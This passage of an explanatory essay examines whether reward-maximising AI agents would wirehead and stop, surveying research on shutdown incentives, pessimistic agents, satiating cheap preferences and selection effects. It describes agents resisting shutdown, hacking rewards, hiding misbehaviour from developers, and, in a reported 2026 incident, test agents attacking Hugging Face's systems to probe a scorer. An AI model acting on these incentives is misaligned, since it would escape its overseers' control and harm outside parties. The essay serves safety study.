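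The undiscounted agent also always has a strong incentive to reduce the risk further. Cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would multiply its expected total reward by another ten. For the agent with γ = 0.9, the same cut would add less than a tenth of one reward.

### Changing the cap

Lowering the maximum reward, R, would not make the agent less ambitious, because R multiplies both totals equally. An agent that can get 1,000,000 per step needs exactly the same chance of success as one that can get 1. A cap on each reward still helps, because without one the agent could keep increasing the number. Each extra bit of memory roughly doubles the largest whole number a register can hold, so the agent would have a reason to turn whatever it could reach into memory.

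The agent might also try to fit more steps into each second. If it values how many rewarded steps it gets, not how many hours they take, it gains by running faster. That takes energy and better hardware, so a cap on each reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will need few resources.

Limiting the lifetime total is more effective. If an agent that doesn't discount cares about only its first 50 rewards, it can expect to collect about 39.5 of them at a 1% risk and 48.8 at 0.1%. It would then need a chance of success above 81% to justify the attempt, up from 10%. If it could collect all 50 in a single step, it would have nothing left to protect, unless it began to doubt that it had received them. To avoid this problem of the ten paperclips, the designer would have to make the agent accept some probability, such as 95%, as good enough.

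One of the two kinds of agent that pinyaka expected to settle cares only about immediate reward, and is described in the last row of the table. The other cares about the ratio of the reward it gets to the reward it can process. It will settle only if it doesn't also care how long that ratio stays at its maximum.

### Where zero lies

The calculation counts a shutdown as worth zero, so an agent's attitude to survival depends on how its other rewards compare with zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this for AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, which theorists had treated as a technical nuisance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, the agent gives itself a 1% chance of dying before the next observation.

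"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that shifting every reward by the same amount can radically change what a reward-maximising agent does. For an agent that can't die, subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference, because all its options get worse by the same amount. But if the agent can die and death is worth 0, the same change can remove its incentive to stay alive. Rewards that ran from 0 to 1 now run from −1 to 0, so an agent that holds its reward at the maximum gets 0 at every step, the same as if it were dead. It therefore gains nothing by reducing its risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1%.

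If the designer subtracts 2, the best reward is −1. The agent's expected total is then −100 at a 1% risk and −1,000 at 0.1%, so it would prefer the higher risk and might try to provoke a shutdown. Setting the best reward at exactly zero may not make a wireheaded agent settle either. It would still have reason to avoid losing control of its reward while it kept running, since its owners could then give it negative rewards again. It might prevent that by making them shut it down, or by keeping them away from the reward channel.

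### Whether it could just stop worrying

An agent willing to falsify its reward might also falsify its forecasts. It could edit its own beliefs to predict a 100% chance of survival, which would be much easier than overpowering anyone who might shut it down.

An agent that judges the edit by its present beliefs has no reason to make it. It can foresee that people will be just as likely to switch it off afterwards, so its expected total is 100 with or without the edit. If the false confidence would stop it from protecting itself, the agent loses up to 900 by making the edit. Falsifying the reward is different because the agent's goal is the reward, and it does receive the false reward.

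An agent that didn't understand its own workings might still disable itself by accident. It could notice that high rewards go together with a large number at a certain place in a computer, and write a large number there without realising that the place was part of its own planning program. For this to happen, the agent would have to be clever enough to rewrite its program but unable to recognise it. It might also have already built a second program to guard its reward, which could carry on without it.

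### Whether people would be in the way

A reward maximiser that tries to survive won't necessarily fight. It might need only a computer, a power supply and a safe place, and it could look for them far from anyone who might interfere. In one version of this idea, the agent takes its reward button into deep space and holds it down until the agent's battery dies.

An agent that controls its own reward would leave Earth if it expected to survive longer by leaving than by staying, but there are reasons to doubt that leaving would help it survive longer. The people it left behind had already built one powerful AI and could build another, which might try to take its resources. A battery would also run down, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards would want the energy of many stars, including the Sun, to make its reward last. In their article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that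 deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

That conclusion does not follow from the failure of premise (4) alone. The calculation shows that a far-sighted reward maximiser has a motive to reduce the risk of shutdown. Whether this leads it to attack people depends on its chance of winning, how closely they are watching it, and whether it has a safer option, such as making itself too useful to switch off. A weak agent might reasonably decide that being helpful is the best way to protect its reward.

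### Agents that would settle

Some designs remove the motive by limiting what the agent cares about. A chess program that cares only about the current game might learn to falsify the result, but it would have little reason to protect itself once the game is over. Its designers would still have to make sure it couldn't do much harm before then. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* develops such a design, BoMAI, in response to the expectation that AIXI would eventually hijack its reward. The algorithm is well defined, but no real computer could run it.

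Another approach is to make the agent cautious about doing anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%, then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of them. It lets a human mentor choose when every plan looks worthless or the mentor seems likely to do much better.

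Suppose the agent has never disabled an off switch. One of its models fits all its experience so far but predicts that disabling the switch will bring zero reward forever. If the agent gives this model a probability above 5%, the collection must include it, because the models left out have a combined probability below 5%. The worst case for disabling the switch is then zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor.

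Cohen and Hutter prove that, as the agent becomes more pessimistic, the probability that it will ever be the first to cause a given kind of event approaches zero. The proof covers events that the agent's models are complex enough to detect, and the designers don't have to list them in advance. It should also cover the first act of tampering with the reward, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never become a wirehead. But the agent wouldn't avoid a catastrophe that its mentor had already caused, and an agent with rich models of the world couldn't feasibly compute the full method.

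Developers could also give an agent the reward it wants, so that it has no need to seize it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 forum post, proposes this for AIs that want something easy to provide, such as a high score on each task. In its example, developers give an imaginary AI called Alex the top reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They also give it a small bonus for good work. The post compares this with feeding people, who are less likely to steal when they have enough to eat.

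An AI whose wants take few resources to satisfy would then have little to gain by taking over. In the post's example, Alex would not give up a certain reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of 0. If it is 95% sure that the developers will keep their promise, it would therefore need to be more than about 94% sure of seizing control before it tried. This reasoning fits an AI that cares about each task separately, but one that added up its rewards over the whole future would still care about keeping its supply of reward secure, as in the first row of the table.

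The post acknowledges that satisfying an AI won't be enough once it is vastly more powerful than humanity, because it could then trust its own control more than anyone's promise. The AI might also become lazy, or it might have more ambitious goals and pursue them harder once its need for reward is met. Finding out what the AI wants is also difficult. In two trials that offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of charitable donations as payment, the model reluctantly chose in one and refused to choose in the other.

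Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers prepare for this during training. If an AI learns to hack its rewards, they should try to make the habit develop into a harmless wish for reward, which they could satisfy later, instead of a wish for long-term power. This resembles Manheim's safety valve, but the AI keeps working, and the plan doesn't depend on it disabling itself.

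### Selection against agents that stop working

Even if many possible agents would wirehead and do nothing else, they may be rare among the agents that last. In *How Likely Is Wireheading?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that an animal that prefers a drug to food or sex is less likely to pass on its genes. If the drug is common enough where the species lives, evolution will favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Tomasik thinks boredom and diminishing returns have a similar function, since an animal that never tired of one source of reward might stay with it until it died of thirst.

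Evolution has also made some rewards hard to fake. Tomasik points out that a person feels relief when she believes she has escaped a predator, but she can't produce that relief by deciding to believe it, because she can't consciously control the connections in her brain that store her beliefs. The pleasure of being loved is harder to fake than the pleasure of touch for the same reason. But people sometimes acquire comforting beliefs by accident, and they can seek them out by joining a cult or reading only news they agree with.

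This protection works best against temptations that have existed for many generations, and electrodes are too recent for that. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) list other new temptations, including games and social networks, and possible future ones, such as genetic changes and tiny robots. They fear that people might abandon all external activities, though they also think such technologies could make life more interesting. Descendants of the people who refused these technologies might eventually repopulate the world, but that would not save a society that had already stopped growing food.

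Developers select among AIs much faster than evolution selects among animals. They retrain or replace a system that stops doing its job. When Tomasik asked Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber replied that the survivors would be those that did not.

This doesn't tell us how often new systems would take the shortcut, because we mostly see the ones developers kept, and it doesn't make those systems safe. Suppose that out of 100 AIs, 60 seize their reward and stop working, 10 seize it but do enough work to avoid suspicion, and 30 never take the shortcut. Scrapping the first 60 would raise the share of secret wireheads from 10% to 25%. The proposal for satisfying cheap preferences describes a similar effect in training, where punishing the misbehaviour that developers catch leaves an AI with misbehaviour they are less likely to catch.

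Selection also needs more than one round. It can weed out rats that starve at the lever, since other rats can replace them, but it would do nothing about an AI that had already made itself impossible to replace.

### Too stupid or too smart to wirehead

Tomasik doubts that wireheading would be very common even without selection. A simple learner doesn't know how to fake its reward, although it may stumble on a way, as a light-seeking robot might by pressing itself against a bulb forever. Such a robot would "generally just get stuck and accomplish little of importance". An AI with a detailed model of the world may know how to fake its reward, but Tomasik expects it to refuse because the change would make things worse by its present goals.

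The second half of this argument is about agents with goals in the outside world, and it leaves out an intelligent agent whose goal is the reward itself. That agent knows how to take the shortcut, has every reason to take it, and is the most likely to defend its supply of reward afterwards. The stuck robot fits premise (4) much better, but it is harmless because it isn't intelligent enough to understand that someone could unplug it, and so it wouldn't resist.

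*Superintelligence and wireheading* raises another objection, that one part of an AI may outgrow the rest and wirehead, like the chooser that rewired its scorer. Tomasik also says he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves, so the behaviour may be more common than his reasoning suggests.

Tomasik doesn't find the refusal reassuring either, because an AI that turns down false success still wants real success. He expects almost any system that plans well enough to seek more resources to achieve it, eventually from space. So a very capable AI could end up competing with people for resources, whether it wants reward or something in the world.

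### A score that led agents into another company's systems

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside account of their reasoning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

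Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answer without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' attempts to get past the check they expected grew into large joint projects, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The narrow goal of a high test score therefore led the agents to act against a company unrelated to their tasks. Someone who expected a score-seeking AI only to tamper with its own score would not have predicted this. The agents didn't control the scorer and weren't sure how it worked, so they had a reason to look for information wherever they could find it.

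Learning how a scorer works doesn't change the score, so the attack was not wireheading. Some of the agents' other projects aimed to tamper with the grading process, and would have come much closer to wireheading if they had succeeded. A test score is also not necessarily a reward signal, since developers can record it without using it to adjust the system.

The agents' ultimate goals are also unclear. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is strange for an agent that cares only about its own score. But some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer, so they may have expected to lose little by taking part. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that they were often unreliable.

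The agents never got secure control of their scores, so the incident doesn't directly test premise (4). A better test would give similar agents a reliable way to set their own score early in a long evaluation, and warn them that somebody might later reset it. Agents that fitted the premise would set the score and stop, while agents that cared about keeping it would look for the person who could reset it.
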